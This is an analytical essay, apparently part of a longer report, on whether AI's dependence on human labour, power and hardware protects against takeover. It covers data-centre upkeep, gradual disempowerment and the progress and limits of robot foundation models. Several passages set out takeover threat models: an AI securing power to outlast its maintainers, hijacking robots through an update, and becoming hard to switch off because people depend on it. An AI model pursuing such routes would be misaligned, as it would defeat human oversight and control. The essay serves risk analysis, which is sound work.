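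### What a data centre needs

Consider a data centre that draws 100 megawatts, about as much electricity as 80,000 American homes use.

| How often | What it needs | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Every second | Electricity that matches demand, and cooling | Power-station crews and grid control rooms, with much automatic equipment |
| Every day | A response to alarms, leaks and intruders | Engineers and guards on site |
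| Every month | Replacement drives, fans, filters and cables, fuel for the generators, repairs to power lines after storms | Technicians, drivers and line crews |
| Every few years | New servers and backup batteries, overhauls of turbines | Electronics factories and specialist engineers |
| Every decade or two | Transformers, cooling plant, new machines for making chips | Heavy industry, mines and a few highly specialised firms |

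Suppose everyone stopped work at once. If the grid failed, batteries would power a data centre for a few minutes until diesel generators started, and those typically have fuel for a day or two. It is harder to say how long the grid itself would last. Gas and coal stations need regular deliveries, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when something goes wrong and need staff to restart them. Large parts of the grid would probably fail within days. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries, or one beside a hydroelectric dam, could run much longer.

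The computers that AI runs on would last longer without human labour than their power supply would. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container of 864 servers off Orkney in Scotland and left it on the seabed for two years. The servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar ones on land. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software dealt with nearly all of the interruptions, and only three needed significant human intervention. People still have to replace faulty parts eventually. If 5% of the machines failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 77% would still work after five years and 60% after ten.

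An AI that had lost its human maintainers would run out of electricity before its chips wore out. If it secured power, it could operate on existing chips for years, and a single site would be enough to keep a copy of the model running. Growing would be far harder. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Each machine has around 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. To replace its hardware indefinitely, an AI would have to take over that whole supply chain, including the mines and chemical works.

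The maintenance argument is therefore strong against an AI that tries to do without people soon. It weakens as machines take over the jobs in the table, at a pace that depends on progress in robotics. Robots could also create a new danger before they replace most workers. Another RAND paper warns that a single software update could make millions of robots in ordinary use serve a hostile AI.

### Timothy Lee's trillion-dollar AI

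An AI might try to gain power without first killing the people who maintain it. In 2023 the journalist Timothy B. Lee explained in his newsletter, Understanding AI, why he did not fear this. He argued that controlling the world takes workers, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. Few if any robots could repair overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

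Readers pointed him to Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which argues that AI systems would not need to be cleverer than people to defeat humanity. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. If that would be worrying, he says, so is a large population of AIs without bodies.

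Lee replied by asking how an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers would build an army. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. The factory's workers would realise what they were building, and some would report it. On a remote island the AI would have to build ports and airports first, and the American government would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops might make plenty of small arms, but a global war also requires heavy equipment.

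Lee's reply works well against an AI that secretly builds a private army, but less well against one that gets its access openly. Governments and arms manufacturers already have factories, permits and workers, and an AI that ran their planning and purchasing could use these without having to justify itself to local planning officials. Lee accepted something close to this when he told a reader that people would plausibly be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. His remedy was to keep AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure.

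His calm therefore depends on people following that advice, and another reader thought that doing so would be extremely expensive. A third reader proposed banning robots dexterous enough to maintain computers, so that the machines would always need people, and argued that inspectors could spot a dexterous robot more easily than a hidden internet connection. This reader took the embodiment objection more seriously than most sceptics do, by treating AI's lack of a body as a safeguard that people would have to maintain.

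In comments on a separate essay in Understanding AI, Lee argued that a million AIs thinking a hundred times faster than people could design a rocket much sooner than human engineers, but that somebody would still have to build and test it. Physical testing slows any plan that needs new weapons or machines, but it has less effect on plans that use existing ones.

### When the people who can switch it off need it

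AI's dependence on human labour protects people only if they can use it to intervene. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, this requires enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop the activity. They also describe an organisation that keeps the authority to shut down a system but has no acceptable way to provide essential services without that system.

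OpenAI could end the runs of the agents that attacked Hugging Face because no hospital or bank relied on them. If the same kind of system scheduled a region's ambulances, balanced its grid and ordered its medicines, the grid operator could still cut power to the data centre, and the machines could not use force to stop it. But patients might die as a result, so the operator would want to be very sure before acting. An AI without a body could therefore be hard to switch off because people depended on it, even if it did not resist.

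People and AI can depend on each other, and the balance may shift even while AI relies on the same power stations as before. People become more dependent as they forget how to do the work the system has taken over, sell the old equipment and stop training replacements. A city that keeps paper procedures and trained dispatchers can shut the system down and carry on without it. Such preparation doesn't require settling whether AI has goals or understanding.

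### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the fullest account of gradual structural risk. It describes a catastrophe that could happen without malicious AI or a takeover.

1. People influence the economy, the state and culture partly on purpose, by buying, voting and protesting.
2. They also have influence because these systems need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, officials and artists. Even a selfish ruler has reason to keep the people who pay for the army reasonably healthy and content.
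3. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in one role after another. Companies and governments that use it gain an advantage over those that hold back.
4. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them. Changes in one area then spread to others. Companies that rely on AI grow rich and lobby for friendlier laws, for example, and AI-made media shape what voters want.
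5. Eventually people cannot regain their influence, even if they notice what has happened and dislike it.

States that live on oil revenue partly illustrate the fourth step, since governments that do not need to tax their citizens often pay them less attention. The comparison is imperfect because many other things affect how such states are run. Norway, for example, has plenty of oil and a healthy democracy.

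*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the same scenario as a flowchart with a much harsher ending, in which AI spreads, people lose paid work, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. No single agent or event causes this, so the paper's recommendations focus on how society adapts to AI and on meeting people's needs. That outcome would depend heavily on politics, because a society rich enough to automate most work could also afford to support everyone. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people might no longer have enough influence to demand that support.

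The need for physical workers interrupts the third step of this argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI keeps improving at office work while robots lag behind, institutions will still need many people.

### What manual workers could still bargain with

Workers who do essential physical jobs can have a lot of political power. In the winter of 1973–74, British coal miners refused overtime and then went on strike. The government restricted most businesses to three days of electricity a week, called an election over who governed the country, and lost it. Ten years later the miners went on strike again, for a year, and were defeated. Their work was just as physical as before, but the government had stockpiled coal and power stations burned more oil, so the country could manage without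 the miners for long enough to outlast the strike.

AI could weaken manual workers in a similar way, without doing manual work, by making them easier to replace. Suppose a repair needs an hour of diagnosis and an hour with a spanner. If AI does the diagnosis for almost nothing, repairs get cheaper and people order more of them, which is good for anyone who can use a spanner. But if diagnosis was the part that took years to learn, many more people can do the job, and competition may push wages down. We can't tell from economics alone which effect is larger, and it will probably differ from trade to trade.

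Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, expects AI to direct human workers as a stage on the way to a robot economy. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagines superintelligent systems coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones, with the workers supplying only the manual labour. The need for tacit skill would limit this, but much manual work is less delicate than growing cells.

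One of Lee's readers pointed to Amazon warehouses, where people already pick and pack items as a computer directs. If a hostile AI took over the computer, the reader argued, it could send any product anywhere without the staff suspecting anything. Lee said he had trouble seeing how that would lead to taking over the world, which is a reasonable objection. But the example is relevant to structural risk even without a hostile AI, because the staff have almost no say in what the warehouse does, even though it cannot run without them.

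Need for labour and influence over decisions can come apart like this in each of the three areas that Kulveit and colleagues discuss.

| Area | What AI could take over without a body | What would still need people |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Planning, design, accounts, hiring | Building, repairs, nursing, much of farming |
| State | Drafting laws, assessing taxes, processing claims, analysing surveillance | Arrests, inspections, most soldiering |
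| Culture | News, music, films, conversation | Live performance, friendship in person |

The middle column holds most of the decisions and the right-hand column most of the physical work. If robots keep lagging, AI will tend to take over decisions before physical work, which is the reverse of the order that would best keep people in charge. Culture has the least protection of the three, because a film or a news feed can reach an audience without physical labour.

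The work that AI still needs people to do gives them something to bargain with. Police officers can refuse to make arrests, and nurses and line workers can strike. Governments have fallen when soldiers refused to fire on crowds, and an AI that drafts such orders can't carry them out. Refusal is a considerable safeguard against tyranny, but it only works if many people refuse together. Workers who get their instructions individually from an app, and who may never meet, will find that harder than miners who worked side by side.

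### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that all of these worries rest on too fast a timeline. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can and should remain in control of it. It distinguishes progress in AI methods from the useful products that companies build with them, and both from adoption, which depends on how quickly people and organisations change the way they work. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work, which took about forty years.

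AI is adopted even more slowly in dangerous settings, because mistakes there can do serious harm. One example is software that was supposed to predict which hospital patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but an outside study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. It also relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already spotted. Failures like this make hospitals slow to hand over patient care to AI.

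Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They expect many jobs to turn into specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. They expect markets and courts to punish companies that deploy badly controlled AI. They also think a system that took its instructions disastrously literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They regard catastrophe from misaligned AI as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They worry more about structural harms, including inequality and the concentration of power, and recommend making institutions more resilient instead of trying to stop the spread of AI.

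This view explains the laboratory and shop experiments well. Capable models still needed people to catch mistakes, and businesses take time to learn where in the work those people are needed. It is also a stronger reason to expect delay than AI's lack of a body, because it applies to office work as well as manual work.

The argument is weaker for some kinds of work than for others. Anyone can have a chatbot draft a legal letter or a diagnosis without waiting for the law firm or hospital to reorganise. Scott Alexander, writing for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), emphasised this informal use and argued that AI was spreading faster than Narayanan and Kapoor allowed. The project is most worried about AI research, where a handful of companies could automate their own work without waiting for the wider economy. Its scenario *AI 2027* depicts this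 happening within a few years. The new systems would still be limited by chips and electricity, but these companies already have a great deal of both.

Slow adoption may not prevent gradual disempowerment either. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that could take decades, which would give people more time to respond but also more time to get used to it. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on institutions to use that time well. That is reasonable where failures are visible, as with the sepsis software, but less reasonable where each step looks like an improvement to the person taking it.

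In late 2025 the two sides published a joint essay setting out what they agreed on. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a system able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. The AI Futures writers accepted that AI would be a normal technology until then. Both thought that AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems, which is close to the advice Lee gave in 2023. A grid operator or ministry following this advice would have to keep paying people for work that AI could do more cheaply.

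## Robot foundation models, humanoids and the dexterity problem

The embodiment objection assumes that AI will have no body for as long as the warnings apply. Robotics companies are spending heavily to give it one. If they succeed soon, AI systems could do the repairs, deliveries and building work they now need people for, and part of the objection would no longer be true. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told journalists in March 2025 that this was "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Brooks expects the hands of working robots to remain far behind human hands beyond 2036.

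### How a robot foundation model works

A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on data from many robots and tasks, that turns camera images and instructions into movements. A good example is π0.7, which the American start-up Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* explains that the company built it on Gemma 3, an open model from Google that handles text and images, and added a smaller network that produces the movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how it controls a robot:

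1. The robot sends the model images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, with a few earlier frames and the positions of its joints.
2. A planning program, or a person, breaks a broad instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into small steps such as "open the fridge door".
3. An image generator can add a picture of what the cameras should show when the step is done. It draws a new one when the step changes or four seconds have passed.
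4. The movement network starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 small commands, which is one second of movement on most of the robots.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands and then switches to newer ones based on fresh images.

The robot therefore looks at the world again at least twice a second and keeps no map of the room, which is close to what Brooks recommended in the 1980s. The generated picture departs from his method because it is a small internal model of the near future.

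Most training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person moves the robot's arms by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. This is expensive, since an hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's work. Videos of people doing chores are plentiful, but they don't show the forces involved or the commands that would make a robot do the same. Simulation lets a software copy of a robot practise much faster than real time. It works well for walking and less well for handling cloth or opening a sticky lid, because simulators model contact poorly.

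Physical Intelligence also trains on recordings of its earlier models at work, including their failures. A model trained on poor attempts would normally learn to repeat them, so the company labels each recording with its length, a quality score from one to five and any mistakes. When the robot is in use, operators ask for a fast attempt of quality five with no mistakes. Ai and colleagues trained a version without these labels, and it did worse on every task they compared, especially in speed.

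### From π0 to π0.7

The dated list of releases on Physical Intelligence's website shows how quickly the company has added abilities.

| Date | Release | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | π0 | One model for many tasks and several robots |
| April 2025 | π0.5 | Tidying a kitchen or bedroom it had never seen |
| November 2025 | π*0.6 | Improvement through practice, by reinforcement learning |
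| March 2026 | A memory system | Tasks longer than ten minutes |
| April 2026 | π0.7 | Some tasks that were not in its training data |
| October 2026 | Paid-for access in a trial version | Customers can adapt the models to their own robots |

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. The robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying things away or wiping up a spill. They report a high overall success rate, well above those of π0.5 and π0.6. The company that developed π0.7 chose the rooms and scored the attempts itself, and six rooms is a small sample. Testing in unfamiliar rooms is still the right approach, because a robot that works only where it trained is nearly useless in homes.

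Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), which announced the model of that name, describes asking a robot to put a sweet potato in an air fryer. The company had collected no demonstrations of the task, and its staff found only two of their own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some material in a public dataset. Given only the one instruction, the robot made a few false starts and did part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several such sessions, the staff trained the planning program on the spoken instructions, and the robot then did the task much better on its own.

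In the second test, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its recordings of folding came from smaller and differently shaped robots. It succeeded as often as expert operators who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation practice but were using those arms for the first time. This is a modest standard because the arms are hard to control, but the result is still some evidence against the view that a skill belongs to the particular body that learned it.

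The air-fryer result matters more for the embodiment objection. A language model could supply the spoken coaching as well as a person could, at least where the coach only has to know the order of the steps. In the simulated robot tests, language models did better where the hard part was working out what to do, while specialised programs did better where it was touch or timing. Combining the two could avoid some of the weaknesses of each.

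Google DeepMind has built such a combination. Its first Gemini Robotics model, from March 2025, could learn some short new tasks from about 100 demonstrations. Gemini Robotics 1.5, from that September, pairs a model that plans and can search the web with another that moves the robot. In one demonstration, the planner looked up the local recycling rules before the robot sorted some rubbish. Google also transferred skills between a two-armed table robot, a pair of industrial arms and a humanoid. The planner did poorly when Andon Labs tested it on passing the butter, so a model that moves an arm well can still be following a poor plan.

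### Ten steps in a row

Small failure rates compound over a long task. If loading a dishwasher takes ten steps, a robot that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't retry will finish about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To finish 95% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

The result changes if the robot notices a failed step and can try it once more.

| Success at each step | Ten steps, no retries | Ten steps, one retry each |
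|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

Recovering from mistakes therefore matters more than a few extra points of accuracy, which is why robot companies train on failures and corrections. If half of all failed steps could not be undone, the 98% success rate in the table would fall to about 77%. Even at 98%, a household robot doing ten such tasks a day would fail about every four days, and its owner would have to deal with the failure.

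### Brooks on touch, plans and falling

In his September 2025 post *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argued that companies such as Tesla and Figure were collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. Both had said they would teach humanoids mainly from video of people using their hands. They hoped dexterity would emerge from enough examples, as fluent language had.

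Brooks replied that the earlier successes had depended on careful preparation of the data. Speech recognition, for example, used sound processing that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Telephones, cameras and writing already captured speech, images and language in a form that people can understand later and elsewhere, but nobody has an equivalent for touch.

He has good evidence that touch matters. A fingertip has about 1,000 receptors for light pressure, and the whole hand has about 17,000. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she drops matches and takes about four times as long, although she can still see everything and feel the forces in her muscles.

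Brooks objects that the usual method teaches robots the wrong thing. It trains a robot to go straight from what it senses now to what it does next. He thinks people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go, so a robot would have to learn the plan and the adjustments too.

Brooks also explains in the post why he tells people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. Human legs are springy and store energy in their tendons, but most humanoids have stiff legs and rely on strong motors that push hard whenever the robot starts to tip. If it falls anyway, its metal legs can swing with the energy the motors have supplied. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth multiplies its weight by eight, and Brooks reckons the energy in its legs rises at least as much. A taller robot also has further to fall. A half-sized humanoid that seems harmless at an exhibition is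 therefore a poor guide to the danger of one big enough to lift an old person out of bed.

These problems are behind Brooks's forecast that the hands of working robots will still be "pathetic" beyond 2036. When he repeated the forecast in January 2026, he added that the hands "may improve markedly" in those ten years and still be pathetic, because today's are so far below that level. He also said he was confident that the data and the target were wrong, but less sure of his further suspicion that learning might be the wrong approach altogether.

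Brooks's forecast could therefore come true even if robot hands became good enough to replace a server's power supply, because they could still be pathetic next to a watchmaker's. He has not made the stronger forecast needed for reassurance about AI, which is that robots will be unable to do the work that keeps machines running.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, is another prominent sceptic about the speed of progress. His *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to take in the words and images used to train a large model. That is about 13 trillion words, read at 250 words a minute without sleep. Robots have far less experience than this. The shortage is worst for handling objects, because so little of the available data records real contact with things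 (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*).

The Robot Report presents the data gap as Goldberg's answer to Huang and Elon Musk, who expect robots to gain skills as fast as chatbots gained language. Researchers are trying to fill the gap with simulation, video and teleoperation. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, also suggests collecting data from robots as they work. He recommends first making them useful enough to sell through "good old fashioned engineering", meaning conventional methods.

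He likes this approach because a larger fleet gathers experience much faster. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would need ten years to gather 100,000 years of experience, but a million would need about five weeks. If the data gap is the main obstacle, progress could be slow for a long time and then very fast. But the data also has to be varied, and a million robots packing similar boxes would mostly record the same thing.

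The comparison is also weak because it assumes that a robot must learn from scratch, and from as much data as a language model did. π0.7 started from a model that had already learned a great deal about kitchens from text and pictures, so it could learn to use an air fryer from very few examples. But text and pictures contain little information about how hard to squeeze, so the data gap remains for tasks that depend on contact.

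Roboticists disagree about how robots will become reliable. In August 2025, *Science Robotics* published a debate, moderated by Goldberg, on whether the future of the field would be written in code or in data. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports that six leading researchers took part, and that Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for data-driven methods. Even colleagues in the same laboratory disagree, which is a reason to give little weight to anyone's exact date for when robots will be reliable.

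Many participants in this argument have a commercial interest in it. Goldberg is linked to Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort parcels. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors ask him why he bothers when humanoids will soon do most jobs. Humanoid companies have a much larger stake. Fortune (2025) reported that investors valued Figure at $39 billion that September.

### What robot-learning researchers answer

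On Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence say that limited intelligence, not hardware, has held robots back. Sequoia is an investor in the company. Teleoperation gives their view some support. If a person can fold a shirt by controlling a robot's simple grippers while watching through its cameras, the grippers and cameras are good enough for that job, and only the control is missing.

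Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson has pointed out the limit of this argument. A robot that copies teleoperators can do only what they can do, and with today's equipment they feel little force, mostly just open and close the hand, and are precise only to perhaps one to three centimetres. Holson noted that this is enough for folding towels. Learning by practice gets round part of the problem, because a robot can discover a faster or more reliable movement than its teacher used. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 learned from recordings of models that had practised this way, and then folded laundry and built boxes faster than those models.

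Holson also proposed a "Robot Olympics" of fifteen chores that any eight-year-old could do, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. In December 2025, three months after Brooks drew attention to the list, Physical Intelligence reported that it had solved several of the chores by giving its model extra training for each. By April 2026, π0.7 could make a peanut butter sandwich, turn a shirt inside out and drive through a door almost as well without the extra training.

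None of these robots could feel touch in the usual sense. They worked from images and joint positions, and a wrist camera could often show whether the gripper was holding something. Brooks answers that a camera is no help for reaching into a bag and picking out the right object by feel, which many factory workers do all day. He is right about that, and about nursing. But the robots already do some tasks that seem to need a feel for pressure, such as peeling vegetables, so fewer tasks may require touch than he thinks.

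His own account of language models raises the objection he has most trouble with. He writes that most researchers had expected a machine to need experience of the world before it could use language well, and that even he found the success of language models without it "head spinning". One reader of the post asked whether enough video might similarly teach robots to use their hands. The reader also gave a good reason to doubt this, since mistakes can do more harm in a kitchen than in a conversation.

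Brooks's argument about the wrong target already looks dated. π0.7 has a planning program that works through a list of small steps, which is roughly what he said was missing, though nothing yet adjusts the plan by touch. His argument about the wrong data may also weaken. In October 2025, weeks after his post, Figure announced a humanoid with fingertip sensors that it said could detect a weight of three grams. Brooks himself praises an MIT device that records touch while a person moves a robot hand fixed a few centimetres from their own. Sensors alone do not provide years of touch data, but companies can now begin to collect it.

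### Demonstrations and paid work

Videos are a poor guide to what humanoids can do. A dance on a hard, flat floor shows only that the robot has practised that dance. Brooks calls much of the rest "humanoid theater", filmed on sets made to look like homes, with wide, clear paths and no other people. In his January post he complained that all the live demonstrations were teleoperated, and that companies' plans for robots in homes also relied on remote operators. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried 1X's home robot Neo in October 2025, a person in a headset controlled it throughout.

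Some of Brooks's complaints were out of date when he made them. He wrote that humanoids could not get up after a fall or recharge themselves, but videos had already shown several getting up, and the Chinese company UBTech had shown one changing its own battery. These were also demonstrations, but they show that he can be too harsh.

A few robots now do paid work, and some of the most informative examples are not legged humanoids. Nearly all the figures below come from the companies involved, including those that partners of Physical Intelligence (2026) gave in February.

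| Robot | Where | Work reported | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weave's folding robot | San Francisco laundromat | Folds customers' clothes | Remote staff step in to correct folds |
| Ultra's packing robot | American warehouses | Packs online orders | Remote staff needed for 3.6% of one shift |
| Figure's humanoid | BMW plant in South Carolina | Loaded over 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours | One repeated task |
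| Agility's humanoid, Digit | Warehouse near Atlanta | Moved over 100,000 plastic crates | One repeated task, away from people |

Ultra's figure is the most useful because it measures how much help the robot needed. In an eight-hour shift, 3.6% is about 17 minutes, so one remote worker could in theory look after 27 such robots if they never needed help at the same time. That would save a lot of labour, but the figure comes from a single shift of one kind of work, which the company chose to publish.

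These companies are also seeing some of the benefit that Goldberg predicts. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's own recordings to the model's general training, missed grasps fell by 42% and interventions by half. The models seem to need such help for each new job, rather than working reliably on any task unchanged. Sacra, an investment research firm, says the October customers are adapting the models to their own tasks.

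Humanoids have a thin record compared with older machines. Sawyer, a one-armed factory robot from Brooks's former company, ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory before its owner shut it down in late 2025, about 28 times the total for Figure's humanoids at BMW. Not all robot makers disagree with Brooks. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave, told an industry meeting that today's humanoids were the right idea but the technology was not ready, and compared them to the Newton, a hand-held computer that Apple launched too early.

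The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped only about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, most of them from China, and many went to laboratories, exhibitions and entertainers. Brooks cites the head of one company who expects humanoids in 10% of American homes by 2030. That would be about 13 million homes, a thousand times the number of humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. SpaceX increased its launches of the Falcon 9 rocket by 38% a year for eight years, a pace Brooks considers very high for any complex technology. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take more than twenty years. Robots are simpler to build than rockets and could spread faster, but the 2030 forecast is not realistic.

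Falls remain a practical obstacle. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts the power, but a walking robot that loses power may collapse on somebody. A commenter on Brooks's September post, who appeared to work for Agility, said that having a humanoid that could safely work beside people in about two years, around autumn 2027, was a conservative plan. Brooks replied that he didn't expect it that soon.

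### Machines that do without human hands

Robots may not need to match human hands to do the work, a point Brooks makes himself. He expects the successful "humanoids" of about 2040 to have wheels, one to three arms, and often simple two-fingered grippers or suction cups. The German company Schunk already sells over 1,000 kinds of two-fingered gripper, and every arm in the π0.7 tests had a two-fingered gripper.

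Suction cups are his best example. They have become much better at picking goods out of a jumbled pile than any robot hand with fingers. This is partly because firms that ship parcels adapted to them by choosing soft packaging that a suction cup can hold without tearing, so the robots didn't need a better sense of touch.

Engineers have arranged factories to suit machines for decades. At the Japanese company Fanuc, robots build other robots and can run for weeks with nobody present, because every part is in a predictable place. If enough factories worked this way, much production could continue with few human or robotic hands long before 2036.

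Repairs are much harder to arrange in advance. A machine can make a thousand identical pumps by repeating one job, but those pumps may break in hundreds of ways, in cramped and dirty places that nobody designed for a robot. People would therefore still do most repairs after special-purpose machines had taken over most production. Designers can reduce the problem with parts that slide out like drawers, and a new data centre could be built that way. But the power lines and water pipes it relies on are mostly decades old, and replacing them would take a great deal of human labour.

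The embodiment objection therefore supports only a delay, whose length depends on the job. Parcel sorting almost no longer needs human hands, and order packing may follow within a few years. Repairing a cable under a street could need people well beyond 2036, and sceptics have the stronger case when they say that AI cannot soon maintain its own infrastructure.

A machine can be dangerous without dexterity, however. Small drones have no hands, yet they have caused a large share of the casualties in the war in Ukraine. Guiding one to a target requires seeing and steering, which software already handles fairly well. People still build the drones, charge them and carry them to the front, so for now drones need human help before takeoff, though not necessarily afterwards.
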